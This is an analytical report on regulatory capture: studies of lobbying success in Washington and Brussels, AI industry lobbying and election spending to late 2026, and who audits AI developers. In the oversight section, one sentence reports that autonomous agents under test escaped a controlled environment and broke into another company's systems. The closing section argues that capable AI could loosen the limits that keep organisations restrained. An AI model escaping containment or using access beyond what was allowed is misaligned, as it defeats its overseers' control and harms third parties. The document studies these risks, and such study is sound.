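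One reason is that wealthy groups tend to attract wealthy opponents, and often have poorer groups as allies. Only 19 of the 98 issues pitted a side with a large overall advantage in resources against a much weaker one. The stronger side won six of the seven in which it defended existing policy, and five of the twelve in which it wanted a change. These numbers are small, but a statistical model of all the sides gives similar results. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised a defending side's estimated chance of keeping the policy for two years from 76% to 94%, and a challenger's estimated chance of getting a change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the advantage from greater resources was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

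Another reason is that existing policy already reflects the victories of earlier years. American banks at the time charged students a fee for loans whose repayment the federal government guaranteed. Each year Congress left this arrangement alone counted as "no change", even though the banks kept benefiting from it. The sample also leaves out people with no lobbyist. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, money does assure a group a place in Washington policymaking, while the issues of the poor are absent from the congressional agenda.

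The president's administration influenced policy outcomes more than money did. Defenders of a policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for a change, and a 29% chance when it was. In one dispute, drug companies with more resources than their opponents persuaded Congress to drop a provision that would have let others make cheap AIDS drugs for Africa. President Clinton then adopted the provision by executive order.

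In this study, a side wins if it gets the policy it asked for, which is not the same as a check holding. When policy doesn't change, a rule that already restrains a firm survives, but a firm that no rule restrains can carry on as before. The 58 unchanged issues include both kinds, along with disputes that had nothing to do with restraining a firm, so the 60% doesn't measure how often industry succeeded or how often checks held. Baumgartner and colleagues also warn that their method may undercount issues handled only by agencies or courts, where much of the capture that Carpenter and Moss describe would happen.

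### Whose wishes come true

Another way to count is to compare policy with what people want. Gilens and Page did this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 national poll questions from between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, and they checked whether the change happened within four years. They compared the views of people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also counted how many powerful interest groups and industries stood on each side.

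Middle-income support, affluent support and interest-group positions each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them alone. When they put all three into one model, the estimated effect of middle-income support fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the effect of affluent support fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. With the other groups neutral, a change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and about a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance was 16% when interest groups strongly opposed a change and 47% when they strongly supported it. It stayed near 30% regardless of how many middle-income people supported the change. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

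The two income groups usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion the government is following. In these data the correlation between their views is 0.78, even after a correction for survey errors. Bashir (2015) found only 185 questions, about one in ten, on which the two groups took opposite sides. On those questions, the middle-income side got its way 47% of the time.

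Bashir also tested the method on simulated data in which he had set the true effects. He gave middle-income people an effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, but the method estimated it as practically zero in over 20% of trials. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people have no influence. The 47% is also weak evidence that they do have influence, because middle-income people were more likely to favor the status quo when the groups disagreed, and the status quo usually prevails. Bashir accepts that the rich probably have an advantage, but argues that Gilens and Page's study can't measure how large it is. Their model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

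Here a group "wins" when the government does what most of its members told pollsters they wanted. This measure is weak evidence about firms, because the positions of business groups had almost no correlation with the views of the affluent (−0.02) across the 1,779 questions. As Gilens and Page explain, affluent people tend to prefer lower government spending, while a weapons maker lobbies for more spending on weapons. A firm can therefore lose on an issue where the affluent win. The questions also covered only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about, which leaves out nearly all the technical rules that agencies write.

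### When business loses in the European Union

The European study bears more directly on whether governments restrain firms, because most of the laws it covers were regulations that businesses would have preferred to avoid. For *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) interviewed the Commission officials responsible for 70 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 points of dispute and 1,043 positions that businesses, citizen groups and others had taken on them. The officials also placed each position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the situation that would have continued without a new law. The researchers checked 251 of the positions against documents the groups had submitted, and the two sources agreed closely.

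They scored each group's success as

s = |x − r| − |x − o|

where *x* is the position the group wanted, *r* is what would have applied without a law and *o* is the outcome. On a proposal to make car tyres quieter, manufacturers wanted no new limits, which was also what would have applied without a law, so both *x* and *r* were 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100. The outcome was 75. The manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

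By this measure 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups gained and 44% lost. Dür and colleagues explain the difference by the Commission's interest in producing new law. The Commission has little money to hand out, so it expands its role by regulating, and citizen groups are its natural allies. It also avoids proposals that seem likely to fail.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between business and citizen groups. About 36% of the business groups wanted exactly what would have applied without a law, and such a group cannot score above zero even if it blocks the proposal. Of the remaining business groups, roughly 60% gained, close to the figure for citizen groups. The excluded groups' losses are real, but a group can lose and still have influenced the outcome. For example, a manufacturer that feared an outcome of 100 and lobbied it down to 50 still counts as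 a loser.

Businesses scored higher on issues with less conflict among interest groups, averaging about 10 where there was little conflict and −9 where there was a lot. They also scored higher where the European Parliament had less power, averaging 24 where it had only to be consulted and −3 where it had an equal say with national governments. These are simple averages, and the issues may have differed in other ways. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür and colleagues conclude that business interests are no more influential than others in shaping EU policy, which is a more cautious claim than saying they lose more often.

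A win here means that the text of a law moved towards a group's position. The law may still go unenforced, as Volkswagen's diesels showed in Europe. The study also covers only what happens after the Commission has made a proposal. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that businesses may be quite successful at keeping issues off the agenda before then.

### Who pays, who benefits and who is watching

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson proposed an explanation for why industries win some disputes and lose others. He sorted policies by whether few or many people would bear the costs, and whether few or many would benefit.

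| | A few benefit | Many benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: railroads and truckers fight over weight limits | Entrepreneurial politics: car makers pay for cleaner exhaust |
| **Many pay** | Client politics: consumers pay for oil import quotas | Majoritarian politics: workers pay taxes for old-age pensions |

Stigler's theory describes client politics, where the industry is organised and the people who pay are not. Wilson expected a different result when two organised groups oppose each other, because each can watch the other and neither reliably controls the regulator. His category of entrepreneurial politics covers rules that Stigler's theory has trouble explaining, such as limits on car exhaust. Car makers have strong reasons to fight these limits, but each person who breathes the air has little reason to push for them, so someone such as an ambitious senator,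 a campaigner or a journalist has to do it on the public's behalf. The check may weaken when that person moves on.

Wilson's table helps to explain what happened to leaded petrol. For decades a few companies profited while the harm fell on everyone. Then General Motors needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, so there were organised industries on both sides. The example also shows a weakness in the table, because nobody could have used it in 1925 to predict when leaded petrol would move from one box to another.

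The American sample only partly supports the table. Business faced labour unions on 11 of the 98 issues and won nine, although unions are the kind of organised opponent that should be able to match it. On 16 issues, business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, and it won nine and lost seven. Citizen groups, which represent the scattered interests that Olson expected to stay unorganised, seem to have been valuable allies. With so few issues, chance could explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

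Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, put more weight on public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and the managers of large companies mostly got the ones they wanted. Legislators and journalists relied on the managers' expertise. Culpepper argued that this expertise gives managers less influence when an issue has high salience, meaning that the public is paying attention to it, because politicians who side with business may then lose votes. On his account, a firm should mainly try to keep issues out of public view.

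The counts neither confirm nor refute this. Baumgartner and colleagues measured salience by news media and government attention to an issue. Policy stayed the same on 43 of the 64 issues with low or moderate salience (67%) and on 15 of the 34 with high or very high salience (44%). They found the relationship between salience and change too weak to distinguish from chance. They also point out that journalists may cover an issue because a change already looks likely. And a change can favour business, as normal trade relations with China did. The European figures show that business does worse when interest groups disagree, but this disagreement doesn't measure public attention, because groups can fight over a chemical standard that the public has never heard of.

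Public attention may also fade before it can do much good. Legislators pass a law while voters are angry, and leave an agency to write the detailed rules over the following years. By then voters have turned to other issues, but the industry's lawyers are still working on the rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, but the bureau did not issue its payday lending rule until 2017. Lobbying continued after the first two years of the study on 87 of the 98 American issues.

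One of those issues was a dispute over mining waste. In 1997 a lawyer at the Interior Department decided that an 1872 law allowed only one ore-processing site for each mining claim, which typically covers about 20 acres. The mining industry asked Congress to reverse him, but by the end of 1999 it had won only an exemption for a single mine. After George W. Bush became president in 2001, his appointees withdrew the policy, so a study that ended in 1999 would have recorded this as a check that held.

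### A different rate for every sample

Suppose there are 100 disputes in which a firm wants to do something that a regulator could stop. The public ignores 80 of them, and the regulator stops the firm in time in 30% of these. The other 20 are salient, and the regulator stops the firm in 70%. If *q* is the share of quiet disputes, the overall rate is

q × 30% + (1 − q) × 70%

When *q* is 0.8, checks hold in 38 of 100 disputes, 24 of them quiet and 14 salient. Nobody has measured these rates, and the numbers are invented to show how much the overall rate depends on which disputes a researcher sees.

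Suppose an official inquiry follows one failure in ten but only one success in a hundred. The 62 failures would then lead to 6.2 inquiries on average, and the 38 successes to 0.4. Someone who read only the inquiries would think that checks hold about 6% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who read only the front pages. Suppose also that the regulator dropped another 50 rules it would have liked to propose because it expected to lose. A count of how often anyone restrains firms should include those rules.

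| What the researcher counts | Rate at which checks hold |
|---|---|
| All 100 disputes | 38% |
| Salient disputes only | 70% |
| Official inquiries only | About 6% |
| All 100 disputes and the 50 abandoned rules | 25% |
| 100 disputes, half of them salient | 50% |

Every row assumes the same regulator behaving in the same way. The last row changes only the mix of disputes, so even a complete record would give a rate that is reliable only for the mix it covers. The rate also depends on when the count is made, since a check that counts as failed after four years may succeed after ten, by which time the harm has been done. Forecasters therefore have no single base rate to apply to the next firm.

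Defenders of an existing policy have better odds than those who want to change it. Baumgartner and colleagues found this across all kinds of issues, and Kang found it in energy policy, though her result depended partly on her choice of model. This advantage helps a firm when no rule covers what it is doing and hurts it when it wants to weaken an established rule, as it hurt the refiners who tried to relax the limits on lead in 1982.

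Business also does worse when organised opponents fight it, and defenders of a policy do much worse when the president's administration wants it changed. Both findings come from a few years of lawmaking in Washington and Brussels, and they may not apply to an inspector deciding whether to close a plant. Having much more money seems to help the side defending existing policy, at least for a couple of years. The claim that public attention restrains firms has the least support from the counts and rests mainly on case studies like Culpepper's.

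To learn how often regulators stop firms in time, researchers would need a list of every occasion when a firm wanted something an agency could refuse, including those that drew little attention. The US patent office nearly has such a list for its own work because it must rule on every application it receives, which is why Tabakovic and Wollmann could measure its examiners' leniency so precisely.

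## Influence over AI rules: the record to late 2026

Nobody keeps a complete record of disputes over AI rules. Most were only a year or two old in early December 2026, and many were unresolved. The available evidence is two academic studies, companies' spending disclosures, and what has happened so far to particular bills, candidates and export licences.

### Two studies of influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts about how AI companies try to influence US policy. Agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials consider) came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Interviewees also described influence through academics (10 interviews), control over the information officials receive (9), the companies' status among officials (7) and the media (7). Most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose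 AI. They worried about what industry might do later, and most feared weak rules or none.

Wei and colleagues gave interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect which mechanisms the table listed. They also did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which leaves out the people who know most about the companies' intentions. The interviews took place before the industry's large election campaigns and before Congress first voted on overriding state AI laws.

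In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used research and media reports to list 27 patterns of "corporate capture". They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common types were arguments that regulation is red tape or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

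This count shows which tactics journalists reported but can't measure their effects. An executive who tells a summit that regulation stifles innovation is counted whether or not any official believes him. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, he is lobbying rather than capturing a regulator until someone can show that he and his company caused a rule to change for the worse. Reporters also hear speeches more often than private meetings, so the tactics they report most often may not be the most effective.

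### What the companies spend in Washington

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the watchdog group POGO in October 2026, reports that spending jumped in the third quarter as the industry faced criticism from both parties. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). It was a record quarter for each company, and their combined spending was 61% higher than a year earlier. POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, half of it in 2026.

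POGO's quarterly total is uncertain because it is $1.7 million higher than the sum of the companies' own filings. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, which add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two under the lobbying law. This difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not obviously explain the gap.

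Even the higher figure is small by Washington standards. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Of the 100 organisations that hired the most AI lobbyists that year, 91 were companies or their trade groups, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Many were in industries such as health care and finance, where a firm may care about AI only as a customer.

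The amounts are also tiny compared with what is at stake. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, so its lobbying for the quarter would pay for itself if it raised the company's value by one part in 700,000. Kang found that lobbying on energy policy could be profitable even though it hardly ever changed the result, and the same may be true of AI. The growth in spending is better evidence of rising stakes for companies in Washington than of their success in getting the policies they want.

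The filings also do not show which side a company took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company can list a subject without revealing whether it supported or opposed any particular provision. Anthropic listed the AI provisions of a child-safety bill, export controls on chips, and a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear. In the previous quarter it had also lobbied on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic has publicly called for strict controls on chip exports and Nvidia has fought them, so POGO's total probably includes money spent on opposing sides.

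### The campaign against state laws

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, and states had been writing their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The industry has mainly asked Congress for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about productivity and the speed of AI adoption.

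The boldest attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters put into a large budget bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme. The order can't repeal state laws, but states that keep them risk legal costs and lost funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to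 preempt state law.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the law before any court had ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, relies mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were not the only reason for it, since Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it.

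In Utah, the White House intervened before an AI bill had passed. HB 286 would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

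Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI bill, SB 5, in 2026. CCIA opposed it at a committee hearing and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

In Congress, supporters of preemption have steadily reduced their demands. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have stopped states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published an outline under which state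 laws would stand if they protected people better than the federal law.

That was still a proposal in early December. Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico). A bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

The industry did worst in the Senate, where members had to vote on the record. Its side did better in Utah, through a letter to one legislative leader, and in Colorado, where the talks took place under pressure from lawsuits. This roughly fits Culpepper's argument about public attention, though four disputes are too few to test it. Utah and Colorado also fit Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that a president's administration influences outcomes more than money does.

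### What the 2026 elections can and can't show

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The figures in the table come from Bloomberg's count, which NDTV Profit carried a few days after the vote, and from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
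|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other advocates of AI safety | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own account | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races not yet called |
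| Spent on Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The industry was therefore divided. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. OpenAI was also divided, and Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million after many of its employees objected. Still, both networks promote AI and draw largely on tech money.

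Leading the Future's higher win rate is poor evidence that its money worked, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. If, hypothetically, 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats and 38 of those won, it would need only three wins in the other eight races to reach 41. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Supporting safe candidates may still make sense, since they will be in Congress next year and may remember the help. But Byron Donalds, whom the network supported with more than $2 million in his successful campaign for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation.

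A large national swing also makes Public First's results hard to interpret. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. A Democrat who favoured AI regulation would have gained from the swing even if nobody in the district cared about AI. Leading the Future probably lost some races because of it, such as the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent more than $4.1 million on a losing Republican.

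Bores's defeat is more informative because he lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan, so neither party nor the swing explains it. In the New York State Assembly, he had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a bill requiring AI developers to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that shortly after the first advertisements ran, Governor Kathy Hochul was considering watering down his bill. She signed a softened version that December, though the timing doesn't prove that the advertisements influenced her.

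Yet the network that supported Bores outspent the network that opposed him by almost two to one. Manhattan voters may have had other reasons to reject him, and one race isn't enough to separate those from the effect of the money. His loss can still frighten other legislators. According to Sledge, the AI groups were copying the crypto industry, which had built a large fund to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules and reward potential allies in both parties. But the sponsors of two other far-reaching state laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. The contest over Bores also mobilised donors on his side.

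Public opinion may have mattered more than either network. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities approved restrictions on data centres. Many candidates who campaigned against tech companies won, and legislators seeking re-election can learn as much from those victories as from Bores's defeat.

### Brussels and the chip licences

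AI companies and other businesses got more of what they wanted in the European Union. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that came into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. In 2025, large European companies had asked for a pause, and that October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for deregulation. Birhane and colleagues cite her call as an example of political leaders undermining existing rules.

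The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, which also gave the Commission a practical reason for the delay. The amending law added new bans too, including one on AI-generated intimate images. The delay clearly benefits the companies that wanted it, but it counts as capture only if their pressure, rather than the late standards, largely explains it.

Nvidia's campaign over exports to China raises a similar problem. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The New York Times found, according to a 2026 roundup by Lau and colleagues, that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or assemble servers with them, some with ties to blacklisted firms or suppliers of China's military. In November,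 a House committee chairman released licensing records showing approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 11, 2026. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China.

The sequence suggests that Huang's lobbying had an effect. But supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and officials could have accepted that argument on its merits. Proving capture would require evidence of what the officials believed and what they would have decided without Huang. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which had not passed at the start of December. If the bill passes with those restrictions, Congress will have reversed at least part of what Nvidia won.

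### Two opposite charges of capture

Critics use the word "capture" for two different complaints about large AI developers. Some say the companies want regulation because it will protect them from smaller rivals, while others say they prevent regulation the public wants.

The first charge follows Stigler's theory closely. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models, much as Samuel Insull had urged utilities to accept state commissions. A rule with a fixed cost hurts small firms most. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 5% for one with $100 million. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes the related argument that inconsistent state rules could drive smaller services out of some states. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied officials on subjects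 including antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers might use such protection to warn each other about dangerous flaws, but it could also shield a cartel.

The bills' thresholds weaken this charge. The FRONTIER Act and Utah's HB 286 apply only to developers training models above 10^26 operations, and HB 286 put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. The same $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company at that revenue threshold, and a start-up earning less would be exempt from those duties. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, because the companies making them would benefit from fewer rules. In late 2026 no federal law required a developer to get a licence, so the charge is mostly a prediction about rules that might come later.

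The first evidence for the second charge is that no comprehensive federal law had passed, even though most voters thought AI would be harmful and the Senate had rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters, so the industry can block one by persuading 41 senators. Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, blames lobbying for the government's preference for informal signals over enforceable rules, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by the Financial Times. In Europe, people interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold at which a model counts as advanced.

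Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's money drowns out the public. It reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. But that total includes money from OpenAI and Anthropic or their executives, who funded opposite sides. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said in Infobae that all the money was given to oppose any regulation. That is wrong, because Public First's $63 million was not given for that purpose.

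The lack of a federal law has other explanations. Congress passes few major laws on anything, and the administration believed that a patchwork of state rules could stifle innovation while the country competed with China. Also, a voter who fears AI does not necessarily support a particular audit requirement. Kak may be right about lobbying, but she would need to show what officials would have done without it.

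The second charge has better evidence, because industry or its allies in government fought particular rules, some of which disappeared or got weaker. Where this harmed the public, it would be corrosive capture. The evidence that companies caused the changes is still thin, especially in Utah, where the documented pressure came from the White House.

Both charges can be true of the same company. It may oppose a strict law, lose, and then support a milder version that its smaller competitors will struggle to afford. Susan Dudley described car makers doing something like this on fuel economy rules.

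### Who chooses the examiner

Any rules that survive will depend on someone checking whether developers follow them. The Gujarat experiment showed how much auditors' reports can depend on who hires and pays them. Most of the arrangements on offer in AI leave the choice of auditor at least partly to the developer.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, board supervision and external audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings is not legally required to keep the auditor or stay in the accord.

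Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could see more than an auditor who visits once a year, and might learn about a dangerous test result before a model's release. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Boeing's authorised representatives also worked inside the company, but Boeing paid them, and the FAA did not learn of the simulator test before the first crash. An evaluator whom someone else pays and the company can't remove would be in a much stronger position, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop doing so.

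California legislators have proposed state oversight of the private bodies that examine AI systems. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, and developers would choose which body to approach. If those bodies depended on developers' fees, they would have the same reason to be lenient as the Office of Thrift Supervision had with Washington Mutual. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct there. Enrolment could help expose dishonest auditors, but companies could still look for the least demanding one.

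Whistleblowers act as examiners of a company, though it did not hire them to do so. The right to sue in Utah's HB 286 would have made it riskier for a company to dismiss an employee for reporting a problem. That protection matters most when only the staff know that something has gone wrong, but it still works only if someone is willing to risk their career.

A government agency that pays its own investigators avoids most of these conflicts. The FTC has sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, asking about safety incidents and privacy policies. Earlier, in July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The companies can dispute the FTC's demands in court, but they can't choose a friendlier investigator. However, the FTC can only subpoena a company about an incident after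 it has happened.

The strongest outside check on an AI developer so far came in June 2026, when the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) attributes the halt to cybersecurity concerns, and Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that the government used export controls. Kommersant's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of the same Financial Times reporting, adds that the government demanded limits on access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted them. It also mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6.

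The intervention shows that officials could stop a leading developer quickly, even under an administration that favoured light regulation. Nobody knows what harm an unrestricted release would have done in those weeks, so it is impossible to tell whether the check held in the sense used for Boeing or Volkswagen.

The restrictions on Anthropic's model also depended on officials' discretion. Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the government's written AI policy to letters addressed to single companies, with no rules that apply consistently to all. Anthropic could not replace these officials, but it could lobby them, and so could its competitors. Without a general rule, outsiders have no standard for judging whether officials lifted the restrictions because the model had become safer or because the company had lobbied them successfully.

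## The argument from capture to highly capable AI organisations

The history of large firms gives people who worry about AI a reason for alarm, and gives their critics a reason for calm. Companies have often got the better of their regulators, yet none has escaped all restraint. An argument that starts from both facts and ends in a warning about AI needs six premises:

1. Large firms had the motive, and some of the means, to escape outside restraint.
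2. None of them grew without bound.
3. Regulators failed too often to be the whole reason for this.
4. Internal limits, rivals or other outside checks therefore did much of the work.
5. Highly capable AI may loosen the internal limits.
6. If it does, external checks will have to carry a load that nobody has shown they can bear.

The warning concerns any company or government agency in which AI systems do most of the work that now needs skilled staff.

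Large firms such as Boeing, TEPCO and the cigarette companies had a great deal of money at stake and used secrecy, delay or political pressure to protect it. But each wanted to escape particular rules, not restraint in general. Most firms would lose by defeating the state, because they rely on courts to enforce their contracts and on police to guard their property. History therefore contains few tests of what happens when an organisation tries to put itself beyond all outside control.

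Britain's East India Company came closest. It collected taxes in Bengal from 1765 and later ruled much of India with its own army, until the British government took over its territories in 1858. Parliament restricted the company several times before removing its power, so it did not grow without bound. Still, the second premise is compatible with a firm governing millions of people for most of a century.

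### How much of the restraining regulators did

The main objection to the third premise is that capture usually changed outcomes only a little. Lobbying on US energy policy moved a policy's chance of enactment by a small fraction of a percentage point, and an industry that wins only small changes has not disabled its regulator. Others can also act when an agency fails. California caught Volkswagen while German officials did nothing, state governments sued the cigarette companies, and Washington Mutual collapsed when its depositors withdrew their money.

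These examples support the premise, since they show that something besides the responsible regulator was needed. There is also better evidence for the premise than a count of captured agencies, which could not give a reliable failure rate. Even before Congress created a federal regulator for the railroads in 1887, no American company had grown without bound.

The capture cases are much weaker support for the conclusion. They involve industries that endangered the public, so they are poor evidence of how a government would respond to an organisation that endangered the government itself. Officials who tolerate an unsafe aircraft for years have far stronger personal reasons to resist their own removal than to ground the aircraft.

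Rivals pose a different problem for the argument, because they are an external check on a firm. If they did most of the restraining, loosening the firm's internal limits leaves the main restraint in place, provided rivals get similar AI at about the same time. The argument holds only if internal limits did much of the restraining or if AI weakens rivals too. One developer might get far enough ahead to weaken its rivals if its AI sped up its own research and each advance helped it make the next. Competition also restrains single firms better than whole industries. Decades of competition among refiners did nothing to remove lead from petrol.

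### One clean record, two inferences

Suppose 10,000 large firms have existed and none has grown without bound. Let *i* be the share that had no internal ceiling, and *f* the chance that outsiders fail to stop such a firm. The expected number of runaway firms is

10,000 × i × f

A record of zero suggests that this product is small, but it can't show whether *i* or *f* is small. If outsiders had to stop *n* firms, the chance that they stopped every one is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

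f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Share of firms with no internal ceiling | Firms that outsiders had to stop | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Unknown: the check was never tested |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% |
| 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.03% |

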